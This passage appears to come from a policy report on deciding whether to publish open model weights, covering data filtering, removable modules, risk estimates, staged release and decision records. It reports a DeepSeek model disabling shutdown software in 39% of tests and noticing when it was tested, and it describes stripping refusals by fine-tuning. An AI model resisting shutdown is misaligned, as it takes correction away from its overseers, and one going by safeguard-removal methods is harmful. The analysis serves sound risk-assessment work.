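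*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. After filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computation to learn the removed subject. But those models had under two billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. Casper and colleagues report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers often disclose too little about their filters for anyone to explain such differences. A developer's claim to have filtered its data therefore earns no credit without test results.

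### Why filtering suits biology better than cyberattack

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts found in a small, recognisable part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for hazardous biology when earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had not reliably made models safer. A model needs no specialised knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request, so it can pick up those tendencies from almost any text.

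Some biological data is also easy to sort. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

Hacking is much harder to separate from useful knowledge. A model that can find a flaw to repair it can usually find the same flaw to attack it, and both tasks draw on ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering training data can limit such closely linked abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding ready-made attacks, malware source code and practical guidance for intruders from the training data, and training the model to refuse cyberattack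 requests. After 50 hacking challenges, the developer still judged Beam's ability to attack without human help "competent but clearly bounded". Without an unfiltered version for comparison, the result doesn't show how much the filter reduced this ability, but the ability that remained must have come from other material.

General skill matters more in hacking too. gpt-oss usually failed hacking exercises because it used time and tools poorly, and no developer would filter out the training data that teaches a model to use them well. Attackers can also give a model recent information themselves. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 started from public patches, so keeping old attack code out of the training data would probably have done little to prevent them.

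### Withholding part of the model

Filtering removes knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to keep it for approved users. The method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from all the virology data, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of it, so much of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. A developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers.

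Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting modules gave results close to those from filtering. Training one model with four modules took a fifth of the computation needed to train five separate filtered models.

GRAM did better than filtering when the data was badly labelled. With half of the labels missing, GRAM models without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Filtered models did as well as one 85% of the way through, because the filter missed unlabelled documents. The 60% result still indicates considerable knowledge of the removed subjects, though it partly reflects general skill with language. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also found that confining knowledge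 to chosen weights worked better than filtering when labels were unreliable, though it required some extra computation.

These results are promising but do not yet justify giving such safeguards much credit in a frontier release. Roland and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the removed ability. They did not test what happens when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted text, so the results do not show that the model had lost the ability to hack.

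A developer can also add removable parts to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, which adds "experts" (sections of a network that handle only some inputs), moves hazardous knowledge into them, and deletes them before release. REX then uses light unlearning to remove any hazardous knowledge that remains. Because fine-tuning often reverses unlearning, a reviewer should check how much of the protection depends on it.

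Withheld modules also create a security problem. In GRAM, switching a module back on restores the ability almost completely. If someone stole the virology module, anyone who got a copy could reattach it to the public weights. Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight model had only about 49 million weights, so a thief would have much less to copy than a whole model. The developer would have to guard the module for as long as the public model would be dangerous with it attached.

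### How much credit a safeguard earns

A workable rule is to credit a safeguard only with what testers have shown it can withstand.

| Credit | Evidence required | Effect on the risk estimate | Safeguards that qualify at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The safeguard stops working at download, breaks under a cheap attack, or has no adequate outside test | Use the model's score with the safeguard removed | Filters, monitoring, account checks, refusal training, existing tamper-resistant training |
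| Partial | Outside testers could not break it with a stated budget, but a larger budget or a known type of attack might | Count it only against the attacks tested, and only up to that budget | Filtering of hazardous biology, or a withheld module, if outsiders confirm the result on the model in question |
| Full | It also withstands combined attacks, with information and tools supplied, at the budget of the strongest attacker the risk threshold covers | Treat the ability as absent for the attackers covered | None of those described here |

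A reviewer must also avoid counting the same safeguard twice. If testers fine-tuned a model trained on filtered data and it then scored 30% on dangerous questions, that score already reflects any effect of the filtering. Lowering it to account for the filtering would understate the risk.

A safeguard that only makes tampering harder can suddenly lose its value, because one skilled team can remove it and share the altered model with everyone else. It should therefore be judged against the budget of the most capable attacker likely to share the result, which may be much larger than a typical attacker's.

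Qi and colleagues compare a properly limited claim to the rating of a safe. A "TL-15" safe has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating promises nothing about other tools or a longer attack. A claim about a model should be equally specific. It should state:

- who tested the model and which types of attack they used
- the amount and source of the training data, and what it would cost an attacker to obtain
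- the number of training steps, the hardware and the hours
- how many settings they tried and how often they repeated each attack
- the worst result, along with the model's general ability after that attack

The list of attacks should include some that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because someone running the model can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

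The *Deep Ignorance* result would read roughly as follows: the safeguard's developers made four fine-tuning runs, two changing all the weights and two training a small add-on, each on about 300 million tokens of biology text, in about 17 hours on two processors; the safeguard failed when they combined fine-tuning with supplied text. Reporting compute this way also lets reviewers compare safeguards. The protein-model study does this by measuring how much computation it takes to recover a filtered ability. If that computation costs $100, the safeguard offers little protection against an attacker with the million-dollar budget in OpenAI's study, however many training steps the recovery takes.

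## Turning test results into a release decision

To turn a test score, such as 61% on a set of hacking tasks, into an estimate of harm, a developer has to decide who might use the model and for what, judge how much more often those people would succeed with its help, and allow for errors in the tests. The developer can then compare that estimate with its threshold and choose a release channel.

### Matching abilities to attackers

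How much a model's ability matters depends on who is using it. A model that explains standard laboratory methods could help a novice a great deal but a virologist hardly at all. Yet developers tend to describe attackers vaguely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which James Zhang posted in August 2026, surveys the twelve developers that had published safety policies by April. The start-up Magic was unusually specific in worrying about a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing. Others wrote of "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors without defining either term, and Cohere and NAVER described no attackers at all. Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had mostly published nothing on the subject.

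Zhang proposes describing each attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The table applies this to two invented attackers from the paper.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Runs a model on their own equipment (level 2 of 5) | Builds software around models (3 of 5) |
| Knowledge of the subject | Some specific expertise (3 of 5) | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions (2 of 5) |
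| Organisation | Works alone (1 of 5) | A few people with an informal leader (2 of 5) |
| Equipment and facilities | Access to a university laboratory (2 of 4) | Its own purpose-built systems (3 of 4) |
| Money | Under $1,000 (1 of 5) | $50,000 to $1 million (3 of 5) |
| Time | One to six months (4 of 5) | A day to a week (2 of 5) |

The levels for money and time draw on real cases. For example, nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money.

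Both attackers might count as "moderately capable", but they require different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps people with doctorates plan a long project. The criminals know little about their target, so testers should check whether the model speeds up the criminals' research over several sessions. An attacker's money and time also determine how many tries and how much computation a realistic test should allow.

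Open weights complicate this scheme. Only attackers at level 4 or above can alter a model's weights, and the criminal group is at level 3. If testers matched the group's skill, they would leave the model's refusals in place, but the group could download a version that someone else had altered. An open-weight release therefore needs two profiles, one for the people who modify the model and one for the people who use the modified version. Testers should modify the model with the skill described in the first profile, then use it with the skill described in the second.

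Meta's threat scenarios for biological and chemical weapons cover small, less skilled groups, well-resourced experts, and groups with extensive resources that want to develop something new. Meta may also consider what an attack costs and whether the attackers could get the materials and laboratory space.

### From a score to an estimate of harm

Suppose a developer has tested a release candidate on about 250 hacking tasks, with the hypothetical results below. The testers put equal effort into fine-tuning the candidate and the strongest open-weight model.

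| Model or limit | Cyber score |
|---|---|
| Candidate as released | 52% |
| Strongest open-weight model | 55% |
| Candidate after adversarial fine-tuning | 61% |
| Red line | 70% |
| Strongest closed model | 74% |

After fine-tuning, the candidate is the best open-weight model at hacking, which would put it in the middle tier of DeepSeek's rule. A developer who looked only at the 52% would conclude that it was weaker than a model already available for download. The closed model's 74% doesn't justify publishing the candidate, because the closed model's developer can still monitor and block its users.

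The red line must be based on a judgement about harm. Suppose that 200 groups like Zhang's criminals try each year to break into a company's network and hold its data to ransom, and that each success does $5 million of damage on average. With the tools available on a fixed baseline date, 3% of them succeed. The developer will tolerate at most $50 million a year in damage above that baseline. This allows ten more successes a year, which would raise the success rate to 8%. Experts who have compared the test with real attacks judge that groups would reach that rate with a model that scores 70% on the test, so the developer sets the red line at 70%.

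The same experts expect a success rate of 5% with a model that scores 55%, and 6% with one that scores 61%. On these figures, publishing the candidate would bring the added damage to $30 million a year. The strongest open model already accounts for $20 million of that, so the candidate would add $10 million.

An average of $5 million can hide much worse cases. If one attack in a hundred shut down a hospital, patients could die but the average cost in dollars might barely change, so the developer would need a separate limit for deaths.

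The experts' judgement is probably the weakest part of the estimate. If groups could in fact reach 8% with a model that scores 65%, the red line would be five points too high, and a more accurate test score wouldn't correct that. The developer should therefore draw the line at the cautious end of the experts' range.

### Allowing for errors in the score

The developer allows 6 points for sampling error, which is roughly the 95% margin for 250 tasks. It allows another 5 points because attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did. It could combine the two allowances in either of these ways:

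**Added directly: 61 + 6 + 5 = 72%**

**Combined as independent errors: 61 + √(6<sup>2</sup> + 5<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 69%**

The first figure is over the red line and the second is under it, although the test results are the same.

Adding the two errors directly means assuming that both are as large as the developer allowed for and that both make the model look too weak. This is appropriate if the errors may share a cause, or if one of them is an expected shortfall rather than a chance error. For example, if earlier models gained 5 points on average when outside teams fine-tuned them again, the best estimate of the candidate's ability is 66%, and the 6 points for sampling error are added to that.

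The independent rule gives a lower figure because two unrelated errors rarely reach their limits together. A developer can justify using the rule if each error could go in either direction, both allowances have the same level of confidence, and knowing the size of one error doesn't help predict the size of the other. Chance differences in which tasks the testers chose and random variation between training runs might meet these conditions.

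The candidate's two errors probably don't cancel out. Testers may get less out of a model than attackers will, but they can't get more than it can do, so better elicitation mostly raises the score. The two errors may also be linked. Meta, for example, gives a model a generous computing budget, up to its technical limit or the point where its performance stops improving. If the tasks are unusually hard for the candidate, its score will be too low and may also level off early, leading testers to stop too soon. A correlation of only one third between the errors would bring the combined figure up to the red line. The developer should therefore add the allowances for the two errors directly.

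The team also has to choose the rule before testing. Direct addition rules out any model that scores 59% or more, while the independent rule allows scores up to about 62%. The choice matters only for scores between those figures, and a team that has already seen a score of 61% knows which rule would let it publish. Zhang similarly argues for fixing attacker profiles in advance, as researchers in medicine and economics do with their plans for analysing a trial. The team also has to set the red line, the tasks and the number of tries before testing.

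The developer can still try to narrow the margin with a larger test. With 1,000 tasks, the sampling error would shrink to about 3 points. If the score stayed at 61%, direct addition would then give 69%. But the developer must decide the size of the test in advance and count every task it runs. If it kept trying new sets of 250 until one gave a low enough score, it would eventually pass by luck.

### Why the biology score does not offset the cyber score

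In biology, the candidate scores 40% after fine-tuning, compared with 47% for the strongest open-weight model. The two areas involve different attackers and different harms, so each needs its own red line, and a model has to pass both. Averaging the two areas would make the candidate look slightly less dangerous than the open models, at 50.5% against 51%, but a low score in biology does not reduce the harm to a company whose data is stolen.

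The low biology score doesn't reduce the existing danger either, because the model that scores 47% will still be available to anyone who wants help with a biological weapon. The candidate's marginal contribution in biology is therefore about zero. Even that is uncertain, because the same 11 points of allowances would raise the candidate's score to 51%. The developer still has to check the 51% figure against its biological red line.

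### Zones and release channels

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones according to the risk that remains after mitigation.

| Zone | Judgement | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | Public download, with documentation and monitoring of reported problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, gated download, or a hosted service while the developer considers publishing the weights |
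| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

They want estimates for open-weight models to carry wider uncertainty than those for hosted ones, because safety training may not survive further training. But they don't say what to do when the range includes a red line, as it does for the candidate, whose best estimate is below the line and whose upper estimate is above it. It seems reasonable to treat such a model as red for public download and yellow for channels the developer can still close.

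Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several such channels. A developer can give defenders early access so they can fix weaknesses before the public gets the model. It can let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, as the company's Tinker service allows, and let vetted safety researchers examine the model's internal workings. It can also open a monitored service to everyone to see how people try to misuse it. Hosted fine-tuning gives users most of the benefits of open weights, but it also allows worse misuse than an ordinary hosted service. The developer can still watch for abuse and cut off access, which isn't possible with a gated download.

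The candidate's developer could first give security firms and makers of widely used software a month of access to the hosted model. It could then open a monitored service to the public while it ran the 1,000-task test. If the upper estimate was below 70%, it could reconsider publishing the weights. It might also raise the red line if it had good evidence that companies had become harder to attack, but not just because the candidate had failed. A few months without incidents on the hosted service would be weak evidence that the weights were safe to release, because the service's guardrails would have stopped many of the attacks that open weights would allow.

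Thinking Machines points out that the stages must also move quickly, or defenders will learn from an outdated model. Each wider channel needs its own decision, and Thinking Machines doesn't treat public download as the automatic last stage. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests whenever the form of release changes.

### Who approves the release, and what the benefits are worth

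At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level before accounting for safeguards. Research and product teams then review the risk that remains after safeguards, with reviewers from other disciplines if necessary. Either executive can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. But the Chief AI Officer also oversees the testing process, so one person is responsible for both the evidence and the decision based on it. Meta's board provides oversight, and employees can report breaches anonymously.

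Separating these jobs would be safer. The people who trained the model shouldn't choose the tests or the rule for combining errors, and the person who approves the release shouldn't have a launch date to meet. At least one outside reviewer should see the full results and be able to delay the release. Tse and colleagues recommend a third-party audit for models that exceed the closed frontier, and lighter checks for those well below it. The candidate is 13 points behind the best closed model, so it might not be audited, even though it would be the most capable hacking model anyone could download.

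The approver should also weigh the benefits, but only those that depend on publishing the weights. A hospital that can't send patient data elsewhere may need the weights. A company that wants to check its code for flaws may be able to use a service run by the developer instead. Z.AI used GLM-5.3 to run a code-scanning service called OpenVuln before it published the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Defenders who run their own models already have an open model that scores six points lower than the candidate, so the added benefit to them is the improvement over that model.

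Developers can use benefits like these to choose between two tolerable options, but not to excuse crossing a red line, because they should already have considered the benefits when deciding where unacceptable harm began. Within that limit, Tse and colleagues expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, depending on their tolerance for risk. Many of the people an attack would harm have no say in the release decision, which is another reason to involve someone from outside the company.

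### Inkling: a release justified by comparison

Thinking Machines published the weights of Inkling, its first model, under a permissive licence on 15 July 2026, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The company held back a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing, and released it on 30 July. It ran three kinds of tests on the two models.

The company's internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and practical ability in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also covered general misuse, including tasks where the model uses tools, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company paired the harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar.

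Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- **Scale AI** looked for general misuse.
- **Handshake AI** tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- **FAR.AI** tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Apollo Research** looked for behaviour that could lead to loss of control, such as scheming and sabotage.

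Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran its tests of dangerous abilities on them. The altered models did about as well as existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what those existing models already posed.

As Thinking Machines describes it, the fine-tuning study was narrower than OpenAI's work on gpt-oss. OpenAI also trained its model on biology and hacking. Thinking Machines mentions only training the model to comply with requests, and NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, refers to "refusal-suppressed variants". The study's results therefore don't show how much capability a skilled attacker could add.

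The company's explanation also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the decision. It gives no scores for dangerous abilities, no error margins, no red line and no details of the fine-tuning, and summarises the outside testers' findings in one sentence. In its comparison of general abilities, Thinking Machines names five open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but doesn't say which models it used as the reference for dangerous abilities. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies.

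The conclusion is still plausible, because Inkling was not a frontier model and the company tested it in several ways. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it still has to work out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, and what should stop a release. Those questions matter more for a model that is better than any already public.

### GLM-5.3: a release in stages

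Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on software flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was still behind both at turning flaws into attacks. These are all Z.AI's own figures.

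Tse and colleagues, three of whom represent Z.AI, say the company released the model in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.AI then opened the hosted service more widely, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations and preparations. The weights appeared on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement.

Press reports disagree about the first two steps. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that the model was available through Z.AI's coding products and API from 14 August. Four days later, *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* still described a limited release to trusted partners, so it is unclear how long the partners had exclusive access.

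Two weeks may have been too short to help defenders much. Z.AI and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. My Big Plunge reports that only 53 of the findings were public at the time of the announcement, while Z.AI was still notifying the affected projects. Attackers could use the same model to look for any flaws still unfixed on 28 August. By October, Epoch AI's researchers had used the model to build their attacks on Firefox.

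Z.AI also kept the base model of GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and achieved these gains by training the model further on a wider range of tasks. Another well-resourced team might have done something similar, so a 5-point allowance for better elicitation can be far too small when the attacker has a developer's resources.

As with Inkling, information about the release decision itself is missing. Tse and colleagues don't name the partners, report the partners' findings or say what result would have stopped the release. They also don't explain what Z.AI changed during the two weeks or whether the changes would survive fine-tuning. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) cautions that the cyber results are not an independent certification of the model's abilities.

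Z.AI was right to use stages, because the model had improved so much that the claim that it added nothing new was harder to defend. But staging helps only if defenders use the time, because it doesn't make the published weights less dangerous. Without a stated condition for the last step, outsiders can't tell whether Z.AI published because the evidence was good enough or because the two weeks were up.

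### What can be done after a mistaken release

Suppose the candidate's developer had chosen the independent rule and published the weights, and an outside team then reached 73% with better fine-tuning. The developer could ask hosting sites to delete the model and its altered versions, but copies would still circulate. Tse and colleagues say the response must then shift to everyone else who can limit the damage.

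If the model is too large for ordinary computers, the most useful place to start is with the companies that rent out access to it. They can check customers, watch for abuse or stop offering the model. IlSoftware.it reports that Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 requires some hosting companies with revenues above a set level to undergo a Z.AI security review. Such a clause gives the developer some influence over the largest hosts, but none over a criminal with suitable hardware. Tse and colleagues also warn that people who upload altered versions don't reliably keep the original restrictions.

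The developer should warn those who can reduce the harm about exactly what the model can do. For cyberattack, these are software makers and national security agencies, which could also use the developer's strongest hosted model to find and repair flaws first. For biology, they are public health authorities and companies that make synthetic DNA, which can tighten their checks on orders. A mistaken release is harder to remedy in biology because defences take longer to build than software takes to repair.

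The developer won't see most of the misuse directly. It can look for similar patterns of abuse on hosted models, monitor altered versions on public sites and share warnings with other companies. An identifying mark in the weights can help investigators trace a copy to its source, although a skilled person can remove it. The developer has to add the mark before release, and should also decide by then whom to contact and who has the authority to withdraw the model.

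It should also suspend any planned release that relied on the same tests until it knows why those tests failed. Other developers should keep the red line where it is, even though the marginal risk of their releases will now look smaller.

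## Recording the tests so that others can trace the decision

Z.AI published GLM-5.3 two weeks after announcing it, without stating what result would have stopped the release, so nobody outside the company can check the decision. A decision record makes that check possible by linking the threshold, tests, results, judgement and approval for one release in a dated file. The decision is traceable if an outsider can follow it from the risk threshold through the threat scenario, test, result and safety margin to the approval, and can see which step was decisive.

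A reader can find the decisive step by changing the entries one at a time and seeing when the answer changes. For the invented hacking candidate, that step was the choice of rule for combining errors, because the other rule would have lowered the upper estimate from 72% to 69%, just under the red line of 70%. The strongest closed model's score did not affect the decision, since the answer would have been the same if that model had scored 90%. For Thinking Machines' Inkling, the decisive step was a comparison with open-weight models that the company did not name.

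A traceable decision can still be wrong, for instance if the experts set the red line in the wrong place, but a critic could find their judgement and challenge it.

### What goes into the record

The record starts by identifying the exact model, which takes more than a name. DeepSeek launched one version of V4 Pro in April 2026 and another in August, and Concordia AI found the August version substantially safer, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026). A file hash can distinguish such versions. It is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file's contents, and changing a single weight produces a different string. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the record. Adversarial fine-tuning creates a new file, so the record also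 needs the altered model's hash and an account of how the testers produced it from the original.

The developer should fix the threshold before testing and record which version it used. A company that wants to keep its threshold confidential can still prove that it didn't change the threshold later. It writes the threshold in a document, publishes the document's hash before the tests begin, and shows the document to an auditor afterwards. If the document's hash matches the published one, the text is the same. The document should include a long random string, because otherwise anyone could find the threshold by calculating the hash for every value from 1% to 100%. The company must also publish only one hash per test, or it could prepare several thresholds and reveal whichever suited the result. OpenAI told METR that it had registered thresholds for gpt-oss internally but did not disclose them.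 If OpenAI had published a hash, METR could later have confirmed that the thresholds predated the results.

The entries on testing should let another team repeat the work. They cover the test set, the prompts, the tools available to the model, the number of tries at each task, and the data, computing time and number of runs used for fine-tuning. The choice of tests can matter as much as how the testers ran them. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4, it committed in advance to an overall set of benchmarks so that the results could not influence the choice. DeepSeek's technical report had indicated that V4 was competitive with leading American models across a range of benchmarks. CAISI found that V4 did worse on some tests missing from that report, including a hacking test and a software engineering test whose tasks are not public. DeepSeek may not have picked flattering tests on purpose, since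 developers tend to tune their models on the benchmarks that everyone reports. In a release decision, it would be more dangerous for a developer to leave out the tests on which its model looked most capable of harm.

The record should give a sample size and margin of error for each score. For comparison models, it should give the version, the effort testers put into each one, and the rule for choosing them. For example, when CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of an American model, it first excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Readers can reapply that rule even if they disagree with it. For human baselines, the record should give the people's training, time and tools, because "expert level" can mean one typical expert working alone or a group that has agreed on its answers.

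The remaining entries record any departure from the test plan, who disagreed and why, and who approved the release and when. Dissent is especially useful to outsiders because the people who ran a test usually know where it is weakest. Job titles can replace names if publishing a name would expose someone to pressure.

### A sample record

The following record is for the hacking candidate and covers only cyberattack. Biology would have its own. All the details are invented.

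| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Model | Candidate 1.0, hash 7c1e…a904; fine-tuned version, hash 2fb8…61d3 |
| Proposed release | Public download of the weights |
| Threshold | Version 3, dated 2 March: at most $50 million a year in added damage from ransom attacks on companies, measured from a fixed baseline date |
| Threat scenario | A small criminal group uses a version of the model that someone more skilled has altered |
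| Red line | 70% on the hacking test, from expert judgement |
| Test | 250 tasks, fixed on 2 March; web browser and command line; ten tries at each task |
| Fine-tuning | Eight runs costing $400,000 in computing; the team tested the version that did best on separate practice tasks |
| Result | 52% as released, 61% after fine-tuning |
| Allowances | 6 points for sampling error and 5 for better elicitation, added directly; upper estimate 72% |
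| Comparison | Strongest open-weight model, fine-tuned with equal effort: 55% |
| Human baseline | Four professional testers solved 32 of 40 randomly chosen tasks, with eight hours for each |
| Deviations | One fine-tuning run crashed, and the team repeated it |
| Dissent | One tester considered the errors independent, which would give 69%; the rule for adding them dates from 2 March and stands |
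| Decision | No public download; a month of hosted access for security firms, then a monitored public service during a 1,000-task test |
| Approval | Head of release review, 20 April; an outside reviewer saw the full results and agreed |
| Test again if | The weights change, the release channel widens, or an outside team scores above 66% on the same tasks |
| Confidential annex | Task texts, fine-tuning data and settings; the outside reviewer holds a copy |

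The 66% in the list of triggers is the fine-tuned score plus the 5-point allowance for better elicitation. If an outside team had scored higher, the allowance would have been too small. The dissent would also help a reader unfamiliar with the argument about independent errors, because it identifies the choice that decided the outcome.

### The STREAM standard

Developers already publish part of this information in model cards, also called system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests, but the content varies a great deal. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, is a standard meant to make the reporting of tests of chemical and biological abilities more uniform. They wrote it because, in their view, many reports lacked the information a third party would need to vouch for the quality of the tests. The first version has 28 criteria in six categories, along with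 examples of reporting that they consider exemplary. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist when writing a report, and outsiders can use them to assess a finished one.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria and examined selected cases in detail. The developers wrote all three reports before STREAM existed, so any gaps are evidence of what developers leave out without a checklist, not evidence that they broke a rule they had accepted.

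STREAM covers only benchmark tests in one area of risk, and McCaslin and colleagues expect to revise it as testing methods improve. A company could report its biology tests perfectly and still not explain why it published the weights. To document that decision, an open-weight developer would also need to report its risk threshold, the release channel, and what attackers could change after download.

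### What DeepSeek promises to publish

DeepSeek's earlier releases illustrate the difference between testing a model and documenting the tests. In 2025 South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the company had run internal evaluations of severe risks. Chinese companies did not announce such findings at the time. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of safety evaluations in the system card, so it was unclear whether DeepSeek had skipped them or kept the results private. Transformer thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, but outsiders could not credit DeepSeek for any testing or point out mistakes in it.

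The policy of December 2026 promises much more. DeepSeek will publish a model card with every general-purpose model and a technical report where appropriate. 程 lists the minimum contents:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and context length (how much text it can handle at once)
- the release channels and licence terms
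- its intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the training data and of how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- a statement that DeepSeek has evaluated the model under the policy, naming the risk areas covered, with a summary of the results, the main conclusions and the reasons for release

DeepSeek already has a place for these documents, since DeepSeek's *Transparency* page lists its models with their release dates, technical reports and model cards.

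The statement would give readers the risks and the reasons for the decision, but much of the work connecting them could stay private. The press accounts mention no promise to publish the test questions, the fine-tuning budget, the red-line analysis or disagreements within the ethics committee. For models in L3, the strictest tier, DeepSeek will record the safety margin internally. Yicai Global reports that the written records must be traceable, so an auditor with access could presumably follow them, but the public could not.

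Readers would also need to know what DeepSeek means by testing without guardrails. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes this as switching off the protections in the service layer, which leaves the trained refusals in place. If a model card mentions only a test without guardrails, readers cannot tell whether anyone also tried to remove the refusals or fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks.

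The promised summary of results includes outside evaluations, but none of the press accounts mentions a duty to commission them or a rule about how independent the evaluator must be. A more basic problem is that DeepSeek's policy summary disappeared from its website within a day. A record that cites a policy is much less useful if readers can't find the version it cites.

### What outside checks add

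Outside testers can make up for some of what developers leave out. Only one of the 37 open-weight model families in RAND's review met all four of the testing approaches RAND proposed. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform covering 15 developers because, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, developers' self-assessments lack standardisation and independent verification, and occasional outside evaluations don't track changes over time.

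DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate V4-Pro-0813, the August version of V4 Pro, and promised not to review, change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. The evaluation covered five categories of risk, including cyberattack, biological and chemical threats, manipulation and loss of control. The model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but it resisted shutdown in some tests.

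Concordia AI cautioned that the improvements since April rest on safeguards that a skilled malicious user can bypass. A decision record for open weights should therefore give results with and without the safeguards, and base its estimate of deliberate misuse on the results without them. Press accounts of Concordia AI's findings do not include both sets of scores.

The timing also limited the evaluation's value for the release decision. 程 dates the report to 25 November, and dnoticias.pt dates it to the following weekend. Either way, anyone who downloaded the model in August did so without seeing the findings.

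DeepSeek promised not to interfere, which makes the findings more credible, but it was still the customer. Concordia AI also helped write the framework that DeepSeek takes its red lines from. If those lines are set wrongly, neither organisation is in a good position to notice, and an evaluator with a different framework would be a better check.

Fangcun AI, another group in Beijing, had fewer ties to DeepSeek when it tested V4.1 Flash-1017. Fangcun AI received no funding, free computing or private access from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. It ran 34 evaluations through the public programming interface, so its results describe the model as DeepSeek hosts it. When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but this fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to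 allow shutdown. Either figure alone would be misleading, so the record should include the wording of the prompts. Fangcun AI also disclosed that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

Fangcun AI ran its tests from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek did not release the model until 17 October. Fangcun AI may have spent the first two weeks testing the earlier models it used for comparison. A version number and a date beside each result would show which model it tested and when.

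GLM-5.2 received several outside checks. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, found it only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had no stated limit to compare these results with.

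The refusals also make the results harder to record. Counting each refusal as a failure could make Opus 4.7 look worse at hacking than GLM-5.2. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 tasks and solves eight of the other ten. Users get solutions to 8% of the tasks, but the model solves 80% of those it attempts. Even the 80% is a poor estimate of its ability, because the ten tasks may have been unusually easy. The record should list the numbers of tasks refused, attempted and solved separately.

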